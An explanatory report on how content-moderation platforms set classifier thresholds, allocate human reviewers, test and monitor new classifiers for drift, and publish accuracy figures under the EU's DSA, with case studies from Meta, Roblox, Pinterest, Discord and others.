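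A threshold of 0.9 is also different from a precision of 90%. If scores are calibrated, the least certain post the system removes has about a 90% chance of violating policy, so precision across all removals will be higher. A platform with an overall precision of 90% may be removing some posts that are only slightly more likely than not to violate its policy.

Human review adds a third option. Suppose a wrongful removal has a loss of *F*, a miss has a loss of *M*, a review has a loss of *R*, and the reviewer always decides correctly. Review then has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *R* / *M* and 1 − *R* / *F*. If *F* is 9, *M* is 1 and *R* is 0.1, people should review every post that scores between 0.1 and about 0.99.

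### When there aren't enough reviewers

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 posts and caught 900 of the 1,000 violations. Suppose its scores are calibrated, people review the highest-scoring posts first, and the platform has these costs. The table shows the results for different numbers of daily reviews.

| Reviews available | Lowest score reviewed | Violations found | Violations missed |
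|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 190 | 810 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 400 | 600 |
| 1,300 | 0.2 | 640 | 360 |
| 2,300 | 0.1 | 780 | 220 |
| 10,890 | 0.01 | 900 | 100 |

Under the cost rule, the platform should review items with scores down to 0.1, which takes 2,300 reviews. If it can do only 500, the threshold has to be 0.5, however much weight it gives to misses. If it can do 10,890, it should still stop at 0.1, because the extra 8,590 reviews would cost 859 and prevent 120 misses, worth 120. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) also found diminishing returns from extra reviews in simulations of systems with two thresholds.

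A platform that can review 500 posts could instead remove the 200 posts above 0.9 automatically. That would wrongly remove 10 harmless posts, but reviewers could spend the time saved on posts just below 0.5 and find at least 60 more violations. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a reason to automate more removals, even if the classifier hasn't improved.

Capacity also changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng cite figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. A fixed threshold overfills the queue when posting volume rises and leaves reviewers underused when it falls.

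Delays grow quickly once reviewers are nearly always busy. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to study its review queues. In one example, moving a queue to a review centre in Texas raised the share of time reviewers there were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, or about 22 minutes. A violating post can collect many more views in that time, so a threshold that keeps every reviewer busy may do more harm than one that leaves some slack. Facebook could use the simulator to replay past posts with a different threshold and see how many more would join the queue. Makhijani and colleagues disguised the scales on their charts, so outsiders can't see which thresholds the company chose.

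Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected harm from relying on the classifier exceeds the estimated harm from making other posts wait. The bar for review therefore rises as the queue gets longer. In their simulations, which assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, this rule did better than methods that ignored the queue.

Platforms may also want people to review posts whose meaning is disputed, such as sarcasm or coded language, but scores near the threshold are a poor way to find them. In Yadav's test, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most (an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). Measuring its uncertainty separately for threats, insults and four other kinds of toxicity worked much better (0.75). The first measure was still better at identifying which automatic decisions were likely to be serious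 mistakes, so a platform that wants to find both those and disputed posts needs both measures.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the thresholds that the Wall Street Journal had reported. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

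If the scores were calibrated, the cost rule implies that Meta treated a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation at the 80% threshold and one-third as bad at 25%, a twelvefold change in the ratio.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* gives Meta's own account of automatic removal, rather than hiding. Meta lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment for content from Israel and Gaza in every language. It wanted to catch more violations, including where there were too few reviewers, and accepted that it would remove more harmless posts. It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. In a related measure, Meta's systems removed copies of banned videos, but Meta withheld the strikes that can lead to a suspension, to limit the damage.

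The lower threshold for Palestinians was the most disputed part. In Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Muslim employees objected internally. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reports that an engineer feared "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and said it had since reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when.

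Meta's argument could be right. If the share of comments that break the rules rose from 1% to 5%, and a classifier calibrated before the surge still separated good comments from bad ones equally well, a comment scoring 0.25 would have a 63% chance of being a violation, so a lower threshold wouldn't necessarily mean a lower standard of proof. But the Journal's story, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), reports that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect. If the classifier misread harmless comments in that dialect, a comment scoring 0.25 could have had much less than a 25% chance of being a violation. None of these accounts gives the share of newly hidden comments that actually broke a rule.

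Even with perfect calibration, aiming for the same results everywhere would treat individuals unequally based on where they are. A comment that scored 0.3 would stay visible if its author was in Lebanon but be hidden if its author was in Gaza.

Human Rights Watch documented over 1,000 cases in which Facebook or Instagram had unjustifiably removed or suppressed content about Palestine after 7 October. These cases are serious evidence of wrongful enforcement but weak evidence about the thresholds Meta had lowered. People submitted them after a public appeal, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also came from more than 60 countries, and Meta cited its spam policy most often. It cited the policies with lowered thresholds less often, although Human Rights Watch judged the handful of removals under those policies to be clearly wrong.

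### Higher thresholds since January 2025

Meta moved the other way in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Truth on the Market (2025) quotes him as calling this a trade-off that would lead Meta to catch less. Meta estimated that it removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

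Meta raised thresholds, turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on user reports. It continued to hide bullying from teenagers proactively, which fits the cost rule if missed bullying harms them more. Because Meta made several changes at once, we can't attribute the results that followed to the thresholds alone.

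Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at over 75%. Part of this probably came from removing less content. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals fell by as much as 50%, and a platform that removes half as many posts at the same precision makes half as many mistakes.

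Precision is a better measure of whether the remaining removals became more accurate. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80–90%. Meta reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026. If the measurements cover the same kinds of removal, precision rose by between one and twelve percentage points from December 2024 to mid-2026.

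We also can't tell how far the number of mistakes fell worldwide, because Meta's earlier figure of "millions" of daily removals is too vague to compare with its later ones. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, cites Meta's figures of at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total.

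Meta said that the share of views that included violations stayed largely unchanged in most areas. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the next year and a half.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
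|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better reviewer training and new review workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to counter the rise. So the trade-off that Zuckerberg predicted occurred for this policy, but its size is unknown because changes in labelling and in what people posted also affected the figures.

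SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, doubts that the stable figures for other policies reflect what is happening on the platforms, because Meta's January changes also affected how the company assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. This objection is reasonable, because if a new rule permits a post, views of that post no longer count towards prevalence, even if users see it more often than before. Meta could answer the objection by labelling the same posts under the old and new rules, as Pinterest does after a policy change.

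### Thresholds in different languages

A single threshold can have very different effects in different languages. If a classifier has seen little of a language in training, it may give harmless posts in that language higher scores, and the platform will remove more of them. It may instead miss insults, which leaves speakers of that language less protected. HaloGuard, for example, had a far higher false positive rate in Indian languages than on the usual benchmarks.

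Roblox deals with the first problem by choosing a separate threshold for each language, so that its voice classifier has a false positive rate of 1% in all of them. Its 2025 documentation for the second version of the model gives precision and recall for eight languages. The last column of the table shows roughly how much of each test set was abusive, calculated from the precision, recall and false positive rate.

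| Language | Recall | Precision | Implied share of abuse in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3% |
| Korean | 64.6% | 78.0% | 5% |
| English | 58.2% | 63.9% | 3% |
| Japanese | 57.7% | 56.7% | 2% |
| Italian | 52.4% | 86.6% | 11% |

Italian has the highest precision because its test set contained more abuse, but it has the lowest recall. Harmless speakers of all five languages face the same risk of a false alarm, but the classifier catches three-quarters of the abuse in German and only half in Italian. Roblox could equalise recall by lowering the Italian threshold, but then Italian speakers would get more false alarms. Under the cost rule, a platform would act at the same calibrated probability in every language, which would equalise neither recall nor the risk of a false alarm. The platform would need enough labels in each language to work out that probability.

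Roblox (2026) reports that the third version has an average recall of 61% at the same false positive rate, with each language weighted by how much people speak it in Roblox's voice chat. This version supports 30 languages, and the weighted average barely reflects recall in the least spoken ones. If a language accounted for 1% of speech and its recall fell from 60% to zero, the average would drop by only 0.6 percentage points.

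A 1% false positive rate is high for a service of this size. The classifier handles up to 8,300 requests a second, so if nearly all are harmless, it wrongly flags about 80 a second at peak. This error rate is easier to defend when the first penalty is a brief warning than if each flag suspended an account.

### Why benchmark scores don't settle the threshold

Benchmarks often count every score above 0.5 as a flag and report F1, which depends on both the quality of the classifier and the position of its threshold. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Laya has 72.3% precision but 6.1% recall on HateXplain, for an F1 of about 0.11. Laya may be unable to recognise hate speech, or its threshold may just be too high for this dataset.

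AUROC avoids that problem by ignoring thresholds, but it gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no platform could accept. A classifier that ranks 1% of harmless posts above every violation and the rest below all of them has an AUROC of 0.99. In the example of a million posts, reviewers who started at the top of its ranking would read 9,990 harmless posts before reaching the first violation.

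Real models can have a similar weakness. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Practically all of the guard's scores (99.8%) were very close to 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A simpler guard that gave only a label had smoother scores and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single constant, reduced this to 1.5%.

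Reporting recall at a fixed, low false positive rate lets a platform compare classifier versions at a setting it might really use. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that English recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second.

A single calibration figure can also mislead if the benchmark contains far more violations than live traffic. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models' confidence in their verdicts with how often those verdicts were right. For Llama 3.1, which tends to flag too much, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. On a platform where nearly every post is harmless, the overall ECE would be close to 0.73.

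## Testing a new classifier before release and watching for drift

A new version of a classifier may give every post a different score, so a threshold that suited the old version can remove far too much or too little with the new one. Platforms therefore tend to test and release new versions in stages. Early tests need few resources and can't hurt users, while later ones are more realistic but put some users at risk.

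### From held-out data to live traffic

The first test runs the new version on held-out data, ideally a reference set that policy experts have labelled. This quickly shows whether the new version fails at something the old one could do. But a reference set has a higher share of violations and hard cases than live traffic, so it can't show how much the classifier will flag in use.

Before releasing a new classifier, engineers can backtest it by replaying recent traffic. They run it on last month's posts, for example, and count how many it would have flagged at each threshold, so that they can choose a threshold that reviewers can keep up with. *SafeChat* (Pereira) describes how the delivery company DoorDash built backtesting into its moderation platform. Backtesting can make a classifier look better than it is if the stored data include facts that nobody knew when the posts appeared. For example,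 if the classifier considers how many violations an author has committed and the replay uses today's count, that count may include the strike for the post being tested.

In a shadow deployment, the new version scores posts as they arrive and the platform records its decisions, but only the old version's decisions take effect. *Shadow mode deployments* (nlathia, 2020) links this practice to the difficulty of knowing whether a changed system will make good decisions, which leads some teams to put off releases. The documentation of ezrules, a tool for managing decision rules, recommends both shadow deployment and replay, which tests the new version on stored data, because replay rules out bad ideas early while a shadow deployment covers patterns that the stored data may lack.

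A shadow deployment also shows whether the new version is fast enough. It can't show how people will respond, because the new version doesn't remove anything, so users have nothing new to appeal and spammers have no reason to change tactics.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

The shadow log shows where the two versions disagree, but people have to label posts to determine which one is right. To compare the versions, they can skip posts on which the two agree, because those posts add the same number of right and wrong decisions to both.

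Suppose the old version is the classifier from the earlier example, which flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 posts, and the new one flags 10,000. The last two columns show the right answers, which the platform doesn't know in advance.

| | Posts | Violations | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 8,000 | 860 | 7,140 |
| Only the old version flags | 2,890 | 40 | 2,850 |
| Only the new version flags | 2,000 | 70 | 1,930 |
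| Neither version flags | 987,110 | 30 | 987,080 |

Reviewers label only the 4,890 posts in the two middle rows, less than 0.5% of the traffic. The new version catches 70 violations that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught, for a net gain of 30. It also flags 920 fewer harmless posts.

Labelling only a sample of the disagreements takes even less work, but it may not answer both questions. With 500 posts labelled from each middle row, the estimated drop in false positives would be about 920, give or take 40. The estimated gain in violations caught would be about 30, give or take 40, so the new version might catch fewer violations than the old one.

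Neither approach shows how many violations both versions miss. With 30 violations in the last row, recall is 90% for the old version and 93% for the new one. If that row contained 1,030 violations, the reviewers would see the same disagreements, but recall would be 45% and 46.5%. Two versions trained on the same labels probably miss many of the same violations, so the platform still needs to label a sample of posts that neither version flagged. To calculate precision, it also needs to label some of the posts that both flagged.

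Posts that two models disagree on are often hard for people to judge too, so reviewers may make more mistakes than usual. The platform should at least hide which version flagged each post, in case reviewers favour one of them.

### A/B tests and Pinterest's surrogate metric

If the new version passes these tests, the platform can let it act on a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%. Engineers watch for obvious problems, such as a jump in removals or appeals, and keep the old version ready so they can roll back. To measure the effect on users, the platform can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what the two groups see.

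A/B tests lack statistical power when the harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of views in the group with the old classifier are of violating content, and the new version cuts this by 5%, to 0.095%. In a random sample of 60,000 views from each group, labellers would find about 60 violations with the old version and 57 with the new one, but chance often moves each count by about 8. The platform would need about 6 million labelled views per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

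Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* that labelling 60,000 items a day for every group in these experiments would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each category of content. Pinterest instead uses a surrogate metric, an easier measurement that stands in for a harder one. As in the Facebook method described earlier, Pinterest sorts content into buckets by classifier score, multiplies the prevalence in each bucket by the bucket's share of views, and adds up the results. The prevalence comes from the labels in Pinterest's daily sample, and each group's shares of views come from complete logs, so an experiment needs no new labels.

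In the earlier toy example, risky content got 5% of views. Violations made up 2% of those views and 0.02% of all others. If a new classifier cut risky content's share of views to 4.5%, the surrogate would fall from 0.119% to 4.5% × 2% + 95.5% × 0.02% = 0.109%.

Both groups use the same bucket estimates, so errors in those estimates largely cancel out in the comparison. Pinterest calculates the difference between the groups daily for at least ten days and applies a sign test, which gives the probability that so many days would show a difference in the same direction by chance. If all ten days show a fall, that probability is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

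In one experiment, direct labelling put a category's prevalence among views at 3.83% in the old group and 3.67% in the new one. The difference wasn't significant, whether judged by the p-value of 0.31 that Xu and colleagues report or the value of about 0.1 that their confidence intervals imply. The surrogate showed a fall of about 4.2% that was consistent from day to day, with a p-value below 0.001.

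The sign test assumes that each day's result is independent, but the same users stay in the same group throughout. If one group happened to contain more people who like the category, the daily differences would tend to point the same way even if the change had no effect. Pinterest checked for false positives with a redesigned icon that shouldn't have affected prevalence, and the test found no effect. Many comparisons between groups that get identical treatment would be more convincing.

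The surrogate may also exaggerate effects. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, direct labelling showed reductions of 19% and 24%, while the surrogate estimated 27% and 36%. Xu and colleagues say that all the surrogate's estimates were within the 95% intervals from direct labelling, but one, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91–1.11%. Across about 300 audits, the surrogate's own interval contained the directly measured value 92% of the time. Some of these audits covered the whole platform, which is an easier test because the surrogate's calibration labels come from the same daily process.

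The surrogate has a more serious weakness when used to test a new classifier, because it detects only changes in how views are spread across score buckets. If a new classifier removed half of the violations in the toy example's ordinary content, true prevalence would fall by 8%, but the surrogate would barely change because the old scores had put those posts in the low-risk bucket. A better classifier is supposed to find violations like these. The published experiments covered categories that made up roughly 1–4% of views, so they don't show how well the method works for much rarer harms.

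*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) found that a different kind of surrogate at Netflix, which predicted long-term results from short-term data, agreed with direct measurement about 95% of the time. But only 79% of the changes that would have been approved using the surrogate had a significant benefit on direct measurement, and the surrogate identified 65% of all the changes with such a benefit.

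### Training on live outcomes

These stages apply when engineers train a model on a fixed dataset, test it and then release it. In November 2020 Facebook described a different approach, the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO), which used live results as the reward for improving its hate speech classifiers. Facebook's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) argues that better predictions on a fixed dataset may not protect people better, for example if the classifier finds hate speech that few people see but misses posts that spread widely. At that point RIO chose which examples to train on, and Facebook was still working to deploy the parts that would adjust the model's design and simulate enforcement.

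Facebook introduced RIO at the end of September 2020 and said its next quarterly report would help assess the effect. Such a report is weak evidence, because news events and policy changes also affect the figures. A model that learns from a live metric may also learn to exploit the metric's flaws, so it needs testing against labels not used in its training.

Meta later applied live feedback to other parts of its system. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes how Meta combined many risk models into one score for ordering human review. The most reliable models changed as violations changed, so Meta adjusted the score with a bandit, a method that keeps trying different options and favours those that work. *Predictive Response Optimization* describes a system that chooses between actions such as banning a user, blocking a request or showing a CAPTCHA, based on their predicted effects on abuse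 and on innocent users. In experiments on automated activity, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram but only 4.5% on Facebook, compared with an ordinary classification system. Success on one service may therefore not carry over to another.

### Four kinds of drift

A classifier can pass every test and still become less reliable after release. One cause is content drift, a change in what ordinary users post or do. In October 2026, Meta traced the suspension of accounts belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement, to "reading" activity by an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). If Instagram's security system was tuned when such activity usually came from hijackers or scrapers, it will make more of these mistakes as more people let AI tools use their accounts.

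Policy drift can make a classifier wrong about content that hasn't changed. Schneider (2025), in *Pinterest bans all nudity in the US*, reports that Pinterest deleted its exceptions for nudity in art, science and history, and for content about breastfeeding and mastectomies. A classifier that had correctly allowed a nude painting would then be wrong to allow it. At first the change appeared only in the American English guidelines, so the right decision also depended on which version applied.

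Labeller drift is a change in the people or models that supply the right answers. When Dobi and colleagues compared models on one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude Opus 4.6. Switching from one to the other could change measured prevalence even if the content users saw stayed the same. Pinterest therefore keeps the model version fixed where possible.

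Attackers also change tactics to avoid detection. Tencer, Evans and Ren say Twitch needs models that react quickly to new methods of returning to a channel after a ban. A better classifier can itself cause this drift, so good results in the first week after release may not last.

### Pinterest's two checks

Tian and colleagues regularly run two tests to find out why the language model that labels Pinterest's prevalence sample might be getting worse. The first scores the model on the newest items in the Golden Set. A large drop suggests that the model handles new kinds of content badly, and Pinterest investigates and may change the prompt. The second repeats the original baseline test with the same model, prompt, and Golden Set items and labels, so a large drop points to a fault in the system, such as a software bug or an unintended change in a component it relies on.

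For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on new items but stays at 90% on the old ones, content drift is the more likely explanation. If it falls to 80% on both, engineers should look for a fault first.

The first test can raise a false alarm because Pinterest deliberately adds items unlike those already in the set, and these may be harder even if the platform's content hasn't changed. The items in the daily sample that people also label could help show whether the content has changed or the added items are just harder.

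The risk score that Pinterest uses for sampling can also become outdated. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the scores of violating and harmless items harder to tell apart, while keeping the true labels the same. Confidence intervals became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe degradation, but bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence. Restoring the original precision in the severe case would take about 2.7 times as many labels. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, while the effective sample size hardly changed. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it estimates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree.

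The reweighting protects only the prevalence estimate. If the same classifier also removed posts, the degradation would make it miss more violations, flag more harmless posts, or both.

### When an alarm goes off

Pinterest smooths its daily prevalence estimates by averaging them over seven days. For a comparison of two separate weeks, the smallest relative change it can reliably detect is approximately

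minimum detectable change = 0.76 × (half-width of the daily 95% interval / prevalence)

The 0.76 is (1.96 + 0.84) / 1.96 × √(2/7). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection, and √(2/7) to the comparison of two seven-day averages.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
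| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These are relative changes, so a 5% rise from a prevalence of 0.1% means a rise to 0.105%. Area C has the fewest labels but the smallest detectable change, which is possible because prevalence and the quality of the risk scores differ between areas. The formula gives Area C a daily interval of about 6.6% either side of the estimate. An interval that narrow requires at least roughly 900 violations among the 10,000 labels. The toy example had only about 100 violations, and its smallest detectable weekly change was about 27%.

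Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. A labelling mistake that lasts all week doesn't average out, and more labels won't fix it.

If the weekly change exceeds the minimum for that policy, the system pages the on-call employee responsible for the metric. A true change equal to the minimum would trigger the alarm only about half the time, because random error is as likely to push the measurement below the minimum as above it. To catch a change of that size 80% of the time, Pinterest would have to set the alarm at about 70% of the minimum.

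Pinterest treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect, because labelling mistakes tend to inflate the figure for rare violations. It relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to subject matter experts. If the labeller is biased, Pinterest corrects the estimates for the affected days. If the experts confirm the violations, staff can check whether the rise comes from a particular country, part of the site or age of content. A sudden fall deserves similar scrutiny, because measured prevalence also drops when the labeller stops recognising a common violation.

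### Releases that went wrong

Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026 over harmless images, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories. According to the company's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), its system matches uploads against known harmful material, and staff review the matches because some are false positives. The system should have paused uploads during the review, but a bug banned the accounts instead and kept the bans in place after reviewers cleared the users. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) describes one user who reported a permanent suspension for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

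This bug was in the action that followed a match, so measuring the matching system's precision and recall wouldn't have revealed it. Discord could have found it by uploading a harmless image known to cause a match and following the account through review. It could also have counted the accounts that stayed banned after reviewers cleared them, a number that should be close to zero. Discord said that it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note on the company's post disputes this.

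Microsoft's Exchange Online email service quarantined legitimate messages as phishing from 5 to 12 February 2026. The company's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule for web addresses, meant to identify more sophisticated spam and phishing. Testing such a rule on recent legitimate mail before release can catch this kind of mistake.

Rolling back a faulty rule doesn't reverse the wrongful actions it has already caused. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that nearly a week after the incident began, Microsoft had delivered some but not all of the legitimate emails its system had trapped. A platform can reverse wrongful actions much faster if it records which version of a model or rule caused each one.

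Pinterest and Meta have explained less. Pinterest blamed "an internal error" for wrongly deactivating accounts in spring 2025, according to TechIssuesToday, and denied that AI moderation was the cause, according to Social Media Today. When Facebook wrongly suspended groups that June, some with millions of members, Meta told Social Media Today only that there had been a "technical error". Either error could have come from a faulty model, a badly chosen threshold or a bug like Discord's, so these cases are poor evidence of how often classifiers themselves fail.

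A mistake that affects one person won't trigger an alarm based on weekly averages. In November 2026, a developer's post about a suspended Google account went viral, and Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google attributed the mistake to its anti-hijacking systems and said it was expanding SMS verification so that more people could recover suspended accounts themselves.

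## The accuracy figures that platforms publish

Under the EU's DSA, online platforms, except small ones, must publish evidence of how often their automated moderation is wrong. Article 15(1)(e) requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. Neither article specifies an indicator, so companies at first chose their own. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) treated the outcomes of users' appeals against automated removals as the relevant measure.

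### What the new template asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template in which platforms report accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Platforms must also explain how they calculated the figures and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as prevalence among views. The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025 and published the results by the end of February 2026.

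Under the template, each platform chooses who judges whether its decisions were right, and on what sample. The template also includes recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally. Removed content contains no missed violations, so recall measured on it alone would always be 100%.

Davy distinguishes operational counts from evaluation metrics such as precision, and argues that the DSA requires the wrong numbers. In a 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which metrics their voluntary reports already contained, and the law's final list is very similar. Davy concludes that the EU mostly made existing corporate habits compulsory, and calls the accuracy information published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless". That was fair when each company picked its own indicator, but it is too harsh for at least some of the filings now that the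 template requires precision and recall. Davy's complaint that the template doesn't define its metrics is still valid, as the first results show.

### The first harmonised figures

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the filings of eight large social media platforms. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is calculated from them and shows what share of the tested items must have been violations if all three figures describe the same items. With accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*, that share is

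(1 − *A*) / (*R*/*P* + 1 − 2*R*)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | About 75% |
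| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The implied shares are rough because some platforms rounded their figures and some may have averaged them over several classifiers. But the shares differ far too much for the platforms to have run similar tests. Facebook's figures fit a sample of almost entirely harmless content, as on live traffic, while TikTok's fit one made up almost entirely of violations.

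TikTok probably calculated its "recall" from content it had already acted on. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which is the same number as the recall. If the two are the same measure, then like the proactive rate described earlier, it shows how TikTok found the violations it knows about. The remaining 6.2% would be violations that its human reviewers dealt with. Violations that nobody found wouldn't be counted, so TikTok could have missed half of the violations on its service and still reported 93.8%.

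Facebook's 52% looks more like real recall, and it is the most informative number in the table. It suggests that automated removal misses nearly half of violations, though people may catch some of those. The figure should also come with a confidence interval, since 10,000 labels in the earlier toy example left recall anywhere between about 50% and 99%. Facebook's 100% accuracy is almost uninformative because violations are so rare.

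YouTube's recall figure of 0.15% can't be the share of all violations that its automated systems caught. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If all of them were automated and they caught 0.15% of violations, EU users would have faced about 17 billion violating items. YouTube must have defined a catch much more narrowly than this calculation assumes, defined a violation much more broadly, or published the wrong number.

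Snapchat's three figures are inconsistent. With 94% precision and 95% recall on the same items, accuracy would be at least about 89%, however common violations were, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have used different samples for different figures. Snap published a second version of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on 1 April, so it may have corrected a mistake in the original.

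The breakdown by language is even less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute, because a classifier that works well in French and badly in Dutch could still get a respectable score for Belgium.

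Some platforms may also lack people to check the results in smaller languages. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), from the Danish Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counts 25 Danish-speaking moderators shared by Facebook and Instagram, 11 at TikTok, and none at LinkedIn, X or Pinterest. A platform without Danish speakers would have to use translation, a language model or outside help to judge its decisions on Danish content.

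### Who decides what was correct

Trujillo and colleagues' table lists TikTok's precision as 97.6%. The same figure appears in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct". It is unclear from the statement who confirmed them. It could have been experts labelling a random sample, reviewers who could see the system's decision, or appeals staff, and these groups would find very different numbers of mistakes.

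Meta's worldwide precision of 91–92% in mid-2026 comes from its own labellers. Other published percentages come from disputes. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could examine.

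| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's precision, 97.6% | Automated decisions confirmed as correct | Automated decisions | Unnamed |
| TikTok's recall, 93.8% | Violations handled without human review | Probably violations that TikTok acted on | Unnamed |
| Meta's global precision, 91–92% | Enforcement actions found correct | Most enforcement actions | Meta's labellers |
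| Internal reversals, 30% | Appealed decisions reversed | Appealed decisions | The platforms |
| Appeals Centre Europe, 59% | Decisions the centre disagreed with | Cases in which it saw the content | The centre's reviewers |

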